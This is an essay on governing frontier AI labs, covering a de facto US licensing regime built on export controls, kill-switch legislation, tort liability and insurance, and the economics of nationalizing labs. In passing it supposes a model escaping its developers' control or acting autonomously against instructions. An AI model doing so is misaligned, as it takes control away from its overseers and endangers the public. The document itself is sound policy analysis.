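Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the US government's current oversight of AI releases a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he wrote for the Center, explains his reasoning more fully. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who may have it early, and tells the company when it may release it to everyone. The action against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that did not cooperate, and OpenAI accepted a "voluntary" restriction two weeks later.

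The same view has support on the right. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), its author predicted when Trump signed the order that it would create an involuntary approval regime, and considered the prediction confirmed by June 26.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order differently, as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping the country's lead in AI. The order and the action against Anthropic are legally compatible. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 preserves every department's existing powers, including the one the Commerce Department was using. Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that a licence was "no longer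 required" to export the models. So for 18 days the government did require a licence, though for access by foreigners and not for release itself.

OpenAI could apparently have lawfully refused the request, so it did not need a licence in the strict sense. But it had just seen its main rival lose its best products within hours of receiving a letter, and Conner's description of the system seems right in practice. The system is a weak form of licensing, in which the state has a veto but does not have to publish a standard, meet a deadline or give the applicant reasons.

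The legal basis is uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source of authority. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. A separate Just Security article on the June order argues that the president could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute authorising it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Free speech is another possible obstacle. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should include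 First Amendment protections anyway.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block releases, but it complained in June that the government had acted outside a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Incumbents, delay and bargaining

David Sacks's charge that regulation favours large labs also applies to the cost of applying for a licence, and secret standards add to those labs' advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies have read the White House framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A threshold can address the objection about cost by exempting small developers, and anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. If not, the state can pay. Officials could address the objection about secrecy by publishing the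 standard and the procedure, keeping only the test questions secret so that labs could not train their models to pass.

Licences also delay useful products. Suppose a safe model is worth $1 billion over a year. A 30-day review costs about $82 million, and it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $9 billion disaster by one percentage point. A review is unlikely to reduce the risk that much for a model no more dangerous than those already on sale. A statute can set a deadline and let the lab supply a limited group of customers during the review, as OpenAI did. It must also specify what happens if the authority misses the deadline. Automatic approval would give labs a reason to overwhelm officials with paperwork, while automatic refusal would let officials block an application by ignoring it.

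The objection about political bargaining is the hardest to answer. An administration that can block a lab's revenue can extract concessions, as the James Madison Institute warns, and its demands may expand from safety to control over speech. Conner adds that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

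The Fable 5 case lends this worry some support. Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's list includes early access to models, teams dedicated to priorities it shares with the government, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. The company describes these as partly a continuation of earlier work, and outsiders don't know which of them officials asked for. Still, a release licence is not supposed to cover matters of internal control such as staff and computing power.

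Conner proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A statute could also limit the conditions of approval to the danger the authority has named. These limits would make bargaining harder but would not end it, because a lab that needs approval for its next model has reason not to sue over the current one. But a government that owned the lab could make the same demands without a pretext, so this objection to licensing is a poor argument for ownership.

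### From the 2023 proposal to a supervisor who can stop a lab

The best-known early proposal for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues (2023). They suggested three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards; registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what labs were doing; and a way to enforce the standards, which might include licences to release frontier models and perhaps to develop them.

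Legislators in California, New York and the EU have since adopted much of the first two, but none has made a public authority's approval a general condition for releasing a frontier model. In the United States, the executive branch has introduced a version of the licence without the public standards that were supposed to come first.

Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would add parts of a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official license the outside bodies that verify labs' safety work, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The state would approve the verifiers rather than the models, so its main task would be to judge the verifiers' quality. The Act would also allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

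The AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutting models down rather than approving them. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. The bill would require the largest developers to keep that ability. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model. The maximum fine for defying such an order would be $20 million a day (Roll Call, 2026). That is far more than California's maximum, but a company that expected to earn more than the fine from a model might still be tempted to contest the order before complying.

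Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor outside the lab who could check its decisions and stop it. The lab would record each important decision before acting on it, including who made it and who challenged it, and the supervisor would read the full record. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect labs to start by publishing who holds each power, then to sign contracts that give an outsider the power to stop them, and only later to be bound by law.

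The advantage of this order is that one lab can begin alone. Its weak point is the contract, because a lab under pressure from competitors may decline to renew it or may choose a supervisor who seldom objects. A statutory supervisor would be harder for the lab to remove but easier for politicians to influence.

Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The US government has now partly tested its power, since Anthropic cut off its customers on the day the letter arrived. But the directive, as Anthropic described it, applied only to foreign nationals, so the company's American staff could keep using the models in their own research.

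## Liability: making the developer pay for harm

A licensing authority has to judge in advance whether a model is safe enough. Liability leaves that judgement to the lab, which has reason to take every worthwhile precaution as long as it expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

The economist Steven Shavell developed much of the theory of liability. His survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) compares two rules. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause, so a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, they pay only if they took too little care, so the court must also work out which precautions were worthwhile and whether the injurer took them. American courts mostly apply negligence and keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

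A court hearing a negligence case against an AI lab would need much of the knowledge that regulators lack. It would also tend to miss precautions that leave no trace. A lab that starts investigating a danger may even create evidence that it could have prevented the harm, which gives it a reason not to investigate.

### Four tests for choosing between liability and rules

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches on four points: whether the state or the injurer knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

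A lab usually knows more than officials about how its chatbot behaves and what it would cost to change it. That favours liability for ordinary harms such as bad medical advice or a leaked customer file. The lab's advantage is smaller for catastrophes, because it has never seen one either, and an intelligence agency may know more about who would misuse a model. Under liability, the lab also decides how much care to take based on its own estimate of the danger, which may be too low. Cristian Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks. Regulators with a better estimate could correct for this by setting a standard.

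The leading labs could pay for most ordinary harms, but an AI catastrophe could cost far more than the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) point out that full compensation for that spill was feasible only because BP was unusually wealthy. A typical large firm would have left much of the loss unpaid.

People harmed by a chatbot generally know which company made it, but victims of AI-enabled fraud often don't know which model the criminal used. Courts traditionally make a defendant pay only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If a hacker could equally well have used any of four labs' models, each lab is 25% likely to be responsible and none pays. Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which each would pay a quarter of the damages. Neither rule helps if a disaster stops the courts from working or leaves nobody to sue.

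Administrative cost is the only test on which liability may look better for catastrophes than for everyday harm. Regulators have to inspect labs every year, whereas courts act only after someone is hurt, so liability saves the most money when accidents are rare. But this saving is tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe could do, and it would vanish if millions of victims had to prove their losses one by one.

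Shavell thinks societies have chosen fairly sensibly, leaving typical accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, the courts would deal with most ordinary AI harms, and rules or licences would cover catastrophic risks.

Liability and regulation can also work together. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the regulator cannot tell which firms are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. Liability then leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, which lets the regulator set a lower standard than it would without liability. This works only if firms have enough assets at stake and face a high enough chance of a lawsuit. Otherwise liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard as if liability did not exist.

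### Why a lab would refuse a precaution worth taking

An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it might do. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), such an injurer treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution saves society $5 billion on average, so the lab ought to take it. But a lab with assets of $200 billion can lose no more than that. The precaution lowers the lab's expected loss by only 0.5% of $200 billion, which is $1 billion, so the lab declines. It would need assets of $400 billion to be indifferent.

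Even a developer with a market value of $400 billion probably could not fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Victims could collect only from what the developer was still worth afterwards, and much of an AI lab's value consists of hoped-for profits that a catastrophe could wipe out.

The lab will also release models it should not release at all. Without the precaution, it expects to pay 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, so it will release any model worth more than that. Releasing a model costs society $7 billion with the precaution ($2 billion for the precaution and $5 billion in remaining expected harm) and $10 billion without it. The lab would therefore release a model worth $3 billion, even though that is less than the cost to society either way.

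Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take precautions. A lab that takes the required precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so the precaution saves it the whole $2 billion it would otherwise expect to pay. The lab now needs only $200 billion in assets to be indifferent between taking the precaution and skipping it. But the rule works only if the court can tell that the lab should have taken the precaution. The lab also pays nothing towards the remaining $5 billion of expected harm, so it still releases too many models.

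### Compulsory insurance

A law could require labs to have insurance for the full $1 trillion before training frontier models. The lab in the example would not buy this voluntarily, because four fifths of the premium would cover harm that it could never be made to pay for. The precaution would reduce a fair premium from $10 billion to $5 billion, so a lab that had to buy the policy would spend the $2 billion that the precaution costs.

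This assumes the insurer can tell whether the lab has taken the precaution. If it cannot, the premium is the same either way and the lab has no reason to take any precaution. An uninsured lab would at least risk its own $200 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot. An insurer would therefore need something like the access METR has at Anthropic.

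A $1 trillion policy may also be impossible to buy. Trout accepts that premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive unless the law capped liability.

The state could instead allow only labs with assets above some minimum to develop frontier AI. But a minimum of $400 billion would leave the field to a few very large companies. It would exclude firms that could comfortably pay for the *expected* harm, here $5 billion to $10 billion, but not for a catastrophe.

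Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose a solution to this for oil drilling and other catastrophic risks. They would hold the firm strictly liable up to the limit of its resources and insurance, and charge it an annual tax equal to the expected harm beyond that limit. In the example, the tax would cover the $800 billion that the lab could not pay, and would be $8 billion without the precaution and $4 billion with it. The precaution would then save the lab $4 billion in tax and $1 billion in expected liability, the full $5 billion, without anyone having to find $1 trillion. But officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and how much each precaution reduced it, and the main attraction of liability was that they did not have to do this.

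### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Weil therefore proposes making labs pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system does smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have done much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the lab risked.

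In the example, the lab escapes $8 billion of expected liability, a 1% chance of the $800 billion it could not pay. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, so the precaution cuts their chance from 10% to 5%. If each near miss brought punitive damages of $80 billion, the precaution would cut the lab's expected damages from $8 billion to $4 billion. This has the same effect as the tax, but the lab pays only when something has gone wrong.

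If near misses were only twice as likely as the catastrophe, the damages would have to be $400 billion, more than the lab owns. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability does not work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He also accepts that it cannot cover indirect harm, such as when one lab's progress leads its rivals to rush and one of them has an accident.

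A lab might also reduce the near misses without making catastrophe less likely. If it could halve them for $1 billion while leaving the chance of catastrophe at 1%, it would save $4 billion in expected damages. Weil replies, in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm would also prevent the larger one. This would require an estimate, and *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests that technical researchers could do the groundwork for it.

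If Weil's proposal had applied to the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI might have owed Hugging Face far more than the breach cost. But a court would have had to decide how much the breach revealed about the risk of catastrophe. Much the same question caused problems for California's reporting rule.

Constitutional limits on punitive damages are also an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, an $80 billion punitive award would be 800 times the compensation.

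Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main instrument, rejecting three other scholars' view that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. His best argument is that liability directly targets the harm developers impose on others, whereas a rule targets only what its drafters could specify. According to Harvard College (2026), by February 2026 he was proposing to combine punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. This combination is stronger than punitive damages alone because insurers would monitor the developer before the first near miss.

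### An industry pool like the one for nuclear power

The United States has insured nuclear power stations under the Price-Anderson Act since 1957. Each operator buys private insurance for its own site. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Together, the insurance and the contributions now come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

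Trout would adapt this model to AI by making the developer alone liable, whether or not it was at fault, and requiring it to carry insurance up to a cap. Trout suggests that a cap far above roughly $200 billion would make labs do less without making them more careful. In the example, however, a higher cap would make the lab more careful. With a $200 billion cap, the lab declines the precaution, as it did without insurance, because the precaution reduces expected payments by only $1 billion. With a cap of $400 billion or more, it would take the precaution. Trout may be right about a lab that has already taken every precaution it knows of.

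Splitting the damages among labs further weakens the lab's own incentive to take precautions. If five labs split the $200 billion equally, each would pay $40 billion, and the precaution would save the lab that took it only $200 million. The other four would together save the remaining $800 million, which gives them a reason to inspect that lab.

Something like this happened in the nuclear industry. Utilities that belong to the industry's own insurance mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The institute once got two senior executives dismissed by showing the utility's board and the federal regulator the warnings that the utility had ignored. Trout also expects a pool of AI insurers to model risks, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, since insurers that share one pool need not worry that this work will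 help their competitors.

AI labs would be harder to organise than nuclear utilities, many of which had local monopolies and could show each other their plants without losing customers. AI labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would probably prefer an outside inspector. The institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant, and Trout does not think insurance can fully replace regulation.

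Making only the developer liable keeps insurance premiums down, but it also gives up a source of pressure on the lab to take precautions. Shavell's list of remedies includes extending liability to others who have money at stake and some control over the injurer, such as a parent company. A large investor that might have to pay would take more interest in the lab's precautions.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

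In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes reducing labs' liability in return for meeting safety standards. The government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own approach to checking labs' safety work. A lab that chose to join one and met its standards could not be sued in tort when customers misused its models. Ball wants these bodies to oversee whole companies, including models used only internally, because individual models change too fast for rules to keep up. He also thinks competing bodies would adapt faster than a central regulator.

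Certification would work rather like the negligence rule, except that a private body would decide in advance what a court would otherwise decide afterwards. If all the danger in the example came from misuse, the lab would expect to pay $2 billion in damages without certification, and it would join if the certifier required precautions costing less than that. A judgment-proof lab therefore has little to gain from joining and would accept only fairly cheap precautions. Better-funded labs might accept stricter requirements, and Ball's plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient.

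The protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, which involved no customer. If a customer caused the harm, victims could sue only that customer, who might be a teenager unable to pay damages.

The table compares these arrangements for the lab with $200 billion of assets.

| Arrangement | What the $2 billion precaution saves the lab | Harm left without cover | Who watches the lab |
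|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $1 billion | Everything above $200 billion | Nobody until someone sues |
| Full compulsory insurance | $5 billion if the insurer can see the precaution, otherwise nothing | None, if anyone will sell the policy | The insurer |
| Liability with a tax on the excess | $5 billion if officials can see the precaution | Everything above $200 billion, unless the state gives victims the tax | The officials who set the tax |
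| Damages for near misses | $5 billion if near misses are common enough | Everything above $200 billion | Victims' lawyers and courts, after each incident |
| Pool of five labs capped at $200 billion | $0.2 billion | Everything above the cap, unless Congress pays | Insurers and the other labs |
| Certification, if all the harm is misuse | $2 billion | Whatever the customer cannot pay | A private certifier under state supervision |

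### Lawsuits and statutes in late 2026

The current lawsuits concern harm to individual users. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits are also pending. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

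Liability suits these harms quite well. The victims know which product they used, and OpenAI could pay damages. Attorneys general can also sue on behalf of people who could not afford to. But the cases will do little to settle what a lab would owe for a catastrophe.

The new safety laws add little for victims, since only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53. Since January 2026, a separate Californian law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A lab therefore can't escape liability by arguing that its agent did something nobody asked for, but the victim still has to show that the lab was at fault or its product was defective.

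The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. By default, though, makers are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exception covers many of the unforeseen dangers for which liability is supposed to be most useful.

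Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. The RISE Act is a narrower version of Ball's bargain that requires disclosure instead of certification.

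### Suing a lab that the state owns

Nationalization would remove most of these tools, including all three parts of Weil's plan. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for negligence by federal employees, with large exceptions, but rules out punitive damages and strict liability. The Supreme Court confirmed the bar on strict liability in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about sonic boom damage from military aircraft. The federal government also generally carries its own risks instead of buying insurance, so no insurer would inspect the lab.

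The act also exempts "discretionary functions", even when officials have abused their discretion. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), courts ask whether a statute, regulation or policy specified exactly what the official had to do. Victims can sue if it did and the official disobeyed, but not if the official had a choice that involved weighing social, economic or political aims. For a national AI lab, this would leave the government liable for breaking specific safety rules but usually immune for decisions that no rule had settled, which are the decisions for which economists think ownership matters most.

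*Allen v. United States* shows how far the exception reaches. Between 1951 and 1962 the government exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued, claiming that fallout had given them or their relatives cancer. A federal judge tried 24 of the claims and in 1984 awarded damages in ten, finding that officials had negligently failed to warn and monitor the people living downwind. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987, holding that decisions about how to run the tests, including what to tell the public, were discretionary.

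If victims sue the contractors instead, the government may cover the damages or replace the contractors as defendant. Schneier and Sanders want to run public AI research like the national laboratories, and contractors operate nearly all of those. The Energy Department indemnifies its contractors against nuclear accidents, and other laws let agencies do the same for unusually hazardous work. Congress decided in 1984 that people injured by a contractor in the nuclear weapons tests could sue only the government, which could then claim immunity. An indemnified contractor has even less to lose from a lawsuit than a judgment-proof company, unless it fears losing its contract.

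Even when victims win, the officials responsible seldom pay the damages. Federal employees are personally immune from negligence suits over their work, and larger awards usually come from a general Treasury fund instead of the agency's budget (fines on public bodies raise a similar problem). This supports Sappington and Stiglitz's point that penalties for officials are limited too, although a minister, like a chief executive, can lose office after a disaster. Sappington and Stiglitz add that public bodies often hire private firms for much of the work, so public ownership does not escape the limits on what a firm can pay.

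A good reply is that a state can pay compensation no company could afford. A bill of $1 trillion would bankrupt any AI lab, but it is about a seventh of what the US government spends in a year. In 1990, after the fallout victims had lost in court, Congress apologised and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties and developed certain cancers. It doubled the sum in 2025. The programme, which also covers uranium miners and workers at the test site, has paid out more than $2.5 billion. Still, the first offer came 28 years after the last of those tests, and Congress chose the amount.

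Congress could help the victims of a national AI lab by waiving the lab's immunity in advance, though this would do less to improve the lab's incentives. Congress can also compensate the victims of a private lab, and Trout envisages the government covering the risks that insurers cannot. To make the private lab more careful as well, the government would have to charge it for this cover in advance and charge less when it took good precautions.

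## What the state gains and loses by becoming the owner

A state that buys a lab spends a great deal of money and usually makes the lab harder to sue. Sappington and Stiglitz argue that the state's main gain is that it can intervene more easily to change something important, which they see as the main difference between public and private firms. A minister can give a state-owned firm an order, whereas a government that doesn't own the firm has to find a legal power and may have to hold hearings and defend itself in court.

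### What cheap intervention changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the burden of intervening in a lab, counting money, time and political trouble, is 1 for a government that owns the lab and 10 for one that only regulates it. The government intervenes whenever it expects the gain to exceed the burden. If the gain is 5, only an owner intervenes. If a model seems about to cause a disaster and the gain from stopping it is 1,000, the government intervenes either way.

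Governments can intervene in private firms in grave cases without owning them. Sappington and Stiglitz point out that governments have diverted private firms' resources in wartime, and that the United States rescued the carmaker Chrysler, though only after public hearings and careful legal scrutiny. Ownership therefore mostly adds the ability to intervene in moderately important matters and to act faster in grave ones. That speed could matter a lot if a model were escaping its developers' control.

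The middling interventions are not necessarily good, because the government judges them by its own gain. As owner, it may delay a risky release for a few weeks, or it may bring a release forward because an election is coming.

Easier intervention also makes the government's promises to stay out less believable. In the example, an owner's promise holds only while the government would gain less than 1 by breaking it. Sappington and Stiglitz contrast Chrysler with France's supersonic airliner, one of their examples of how hard it is for a state to stop covering a public enterprise's losses. Schmidt's soft budget constraint is one result of such broken promises, but the problem is not limited to money. If a minister promises that safety tests alone will decide when a model is released, the lab's director knows that one telephone call could change that.

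Regulation lies somewhere in between, because a regulator who already knows the industry can intervene more easily than a government starting from nothing. It also exposes owners to losses. A power company's equipment has few other uses, so once the company has built it, a regulator could force prices down. American utilities have some protection because regulators must allow them a fair return on their capital, but Sappington and Stiglitz note that the power to set prices is still in effect a power to expropriate. An AI lab is similarly exposed once it has trained a model, because it has already spent the money and the model is worth much less if an authority forbids its release.

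### Diverted investments and two masters

*Privatization and Incentives* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models how this affects managers. It compares the public enterprise with the private regulated firm, two of the types of firm introduced earlier.

The firm carries out a project at a cost C = β − e, where β is what the project would cost without special effort and e is the amount the managers save by working hard. Only the managers know β. They can also make an investment I that no contract can specify. The investment later yields a benefit D if it is used as they intended, or D′ if the state diverts it to another public purpose.

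A public owner diverts the investment whenever D′ is larger than D. Once the investment has been made, this is the right decision even for an entirely benevolent state. But the managers gain from the investment only if it stays where they put it. They foresee the diversion and don't invest, so the state gets neither D nor D′.

In a regulated private firm, the shareholders hold internal control and the regulator cannot take the investment away, so the managers invest. But the managers now answer to both the shareholders and the regulator, and each offers them a separate incentive scheme. Rewarding low costs gives extra pay, called an information rent, to managers whose project was cheap to begin with, so even one party setting the rewards alone would accept somewhat less effort in order to pay less. When there are two, each weakens its own rewards to save money and ignores what the other loses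 when the managers work less hard. The managers therefore make less effort than either a public owner or a single private owner would have wanted.

Suppose that effort costs the managers *e*²/20, so the best level is 10, and that one master would settle for 8 and two masters for 6. The investment costs 1, D is 1.5 and D′ is 3. For the table, assume that managers invest whenever the investment will stay in place or the state will pay for taking it.

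| | Effort | Surplus from effort | Net gain from the investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Public enterprise | 8 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Public enterprise bound never to divert | 8 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Private regulated firm | 6 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Private regulated firm that sells the state the better use | 6 | 4.2 | 2 | 6.2 |

The public enterprise does slightly better than the regulated private firm here, but would do worse if D were above 1.6. Laffont and Tirole likewise find that neither is better in general. The two additional arrangements, which are not part of their comparison, show how much depends on commitment and bargaining. A state that could bind itself in advance would gain 0.5. A state that could buy what it needed from a private firm would do better still, though bargaining may be slow in an emergency and the firm can hold out for a high price.

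A state-owned lab could run into the same trouble, though Laffont and Tirole were not writing about AI. Its safety team might spend a year assembling computers and building tools that detect when a model can break into other systems. An intelligence agency might then ask for both, because the tools can also find weaknesses in a rival's networks. If the minister agrees, perhaps rightly, the next head of the team may avoid building anything that another agency would want. The demand exists, since The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic already has engineers working inside the NSA on cyber operations against China.

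The comparison is less favourable to private labs than the model suggests. In the model, shareholders protect an investment because its benefit, D, goes to their firm. Safety work that mainly protects people outside the firm earns them little, so they might move the computers used for it to the next product. Whether the lab is owned privately or by the state, a law could reserve a share of its computing for safety research. Inspectors can count computing hours, but they would have to judge whether a given experiment was really about safety.

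The problem of managers answering to two masters could also be worse for AI than for a utility. A utility's regulator and shareholders both want low costs, but a lab's regulator may reward managers for holding back a model that shareholders reward them for releasing. The regulator and the shareholders then each have to offer larger rewards to offset the other's. A public lab would avoid this only if one official were in charge of it in practice. Its managers would have at least three masters if Congress controlled its budget, a regulator controlled its releases and an intelligence agency controlled its access to secrets.

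### Officials who want something else

Laffont and Tirole assume in their model that the state wants what is best for the public. Hart and colleagues drop that assumption and reach opposite results for two kinds of self-interested politician.

A corrupt politician privatizes too much. Suppose a politician decides who will own a prison, and an honest official then negotiates a contract for running it that will create a surplus of $10 million. A private owner can bargain for half of the surplus because the official has no other prison to use. Firms competing to buy the prison would therefore pay up to $5 million in bribes to get it at a suitably low price. If the prison stays public, the politician can sell only the job of warden. Nobody will pay a bribe for that job, because the official could replace the warden before signing any contract. The corrupt politician therefore always sells the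 prison, even when public ownership would serve society better.

Patronage, by contrast, gives politicians a reason to keep services in public hands, because they can win elections by handing out public jobs or paying public workers above the market rate. Hart and colleagues suggest that overstaffing can even make quality too high, citing the service on some European state airlines. They add in a footnote that a lazy politician does much the same damage as a corrupt one, because privatization locks the government into a badly written contract.

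The American labs are already private, so politicians would be deciding whether to buy them. A politician who can set the price could overpay the shareholders and take a share of the excess, so corruption could lead to too much nationalization as well as too little. An independent valuation would help in both cases. Patronage might lead a national lab to hire more safety testers than it needs, which would be wasteful but hardly dangerous. It would be more worrying if politicians gave the senior jobs to allies who could not judge the tests.

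Williamson takes a kinder view of officials in *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999). Public agencies typically offer weak financial incentives and secure jobs, and they follow many procedures. People usually count these features as faults, but Williamson argues that they suit work in which disloyalty or dishonesty would do the most harm. He calls the quality such work needs "probity", and his main example is foreign affairs. A company that earned more by closing deals quickly would be a poor choice to conduct diplomacy, because it would have more to gain from cutting corners than diplomats with a salary and a career to protect. He still treats the public agency as a last resort, when markets, private firms and regulation all do worse.

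Some of what frontier labs now do, such as deciding whom to tell about a flaw in cryptography used worldwide, resembles foreign affairs more than selling software. They also do ordinary commercial work, such as running customer-service chatbots. Williamson's argument therefore supports giving a public body custody of the most dangerous findings more than it supports buying whole companies.

It also leaves open whom the staff should be loyal to. Williamson's diplomats must be loyal to the president. In early 2026 Anthropic came into conflict with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A loyal public agency would presumably have obeyed any lawful order on either subject. People who trust the government more than the company will see that as a reason for public ownership, and others will see it as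 a reason against.

The evidence for Williamson's theory is mixed. Da Veiga and Major (2019), in *Governance as integrity*, examined why many attempts to strengthen the United Nations' internal oversight bodies had failed to reduce the risks to probity. Dagdeviren and Robertson applied his broader approach to the choice between public and private water and sanitation services, and found very little support for it, past or present. Neither case is much like a national AI lab, but the United Nations case is a reason not to assume that a public body will be honest because it is public.

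### Government laboratories that contractors run

An owner still has to write contracts, beginning with those for its staff. Sappington and Stiglitz explain why these contracts are often poor in the public sector. Congress can raise taxes to pay for its mistakes, so voters may want to limit what it can pay. Such limits do little harm in routine work like collecting rubbish, but they can be harmful in research, because the best people may go elsewhere and those who stay have less reason to work hard. A nationalized lab whose researchers left for private or foreign rivals would keep its computers and model weights but lose most of its expertise.

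When the US government built the atomic bomb, the physicists and engineers it needed did not work for it, so the army relied on universities and companies, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025). Congress kept the arrangement after the war. The government owns or controls the laboratory, and a contractor manages it and employs the people who work there. The department now employs about 14,000 people, while these contractors employ about 100,000.

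Hart and colleagues point out that the legal owner may not hold the residual control rights. If a government owns a prison but sells a company the right to run it for some years, the company holds those rights during that time. At the national laboratories, the contracts divide the rights.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which subjects the laboratory works on, and with what objectives | The department |
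| Scientific methods and daily management | The contractor |
| Adding a departmental safety directive to the contract | The department's contracting officer, after hearing the contractor |
| Stopping work that presents an imminent danger | Any department employee, at Brookhaven |
| Stopping work for other reasons | The contracting officer, at Brookhaven |

The Department of Energy's power to add directives comes closest to a residual right. Its standard clause, *Laws, regulations, and DOE directives* (2000), lets the contracting officer change the list of directives that bind the contractor "by unilateral modification". The contractor has 30 days to explain how a change would affect cost, performance and schedule, and the officer must announce the decision at least 30 days before it takes effect. An ordinary change may therefore take about two months, but the contractor cannot veto it.

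This right depends on the contract's wording. Another standard clause, the Department of Energy's *DOE Directives* (2024), allows changes to the list only by "bilateral modification", which requires the contractor's agreement. Under that clause, the department has to bargain, much as a government would with a private lab.

In an emergency, the Department of Energy does not have to wait two months. Its safety clause allows the contracting officer to stop work when the contractor causes substantial harm or an imminent danger to health, safety or the environment. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, any department employee can use this power at one laboratory. Under the same terms, a federal employee on site could stop an AI lab's test if they thought it was about to go badly wrong. But the employee would first have to recognise the danger, and the people most likely to notice it would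 work for the contractor, which has about seven staff for every federal one.

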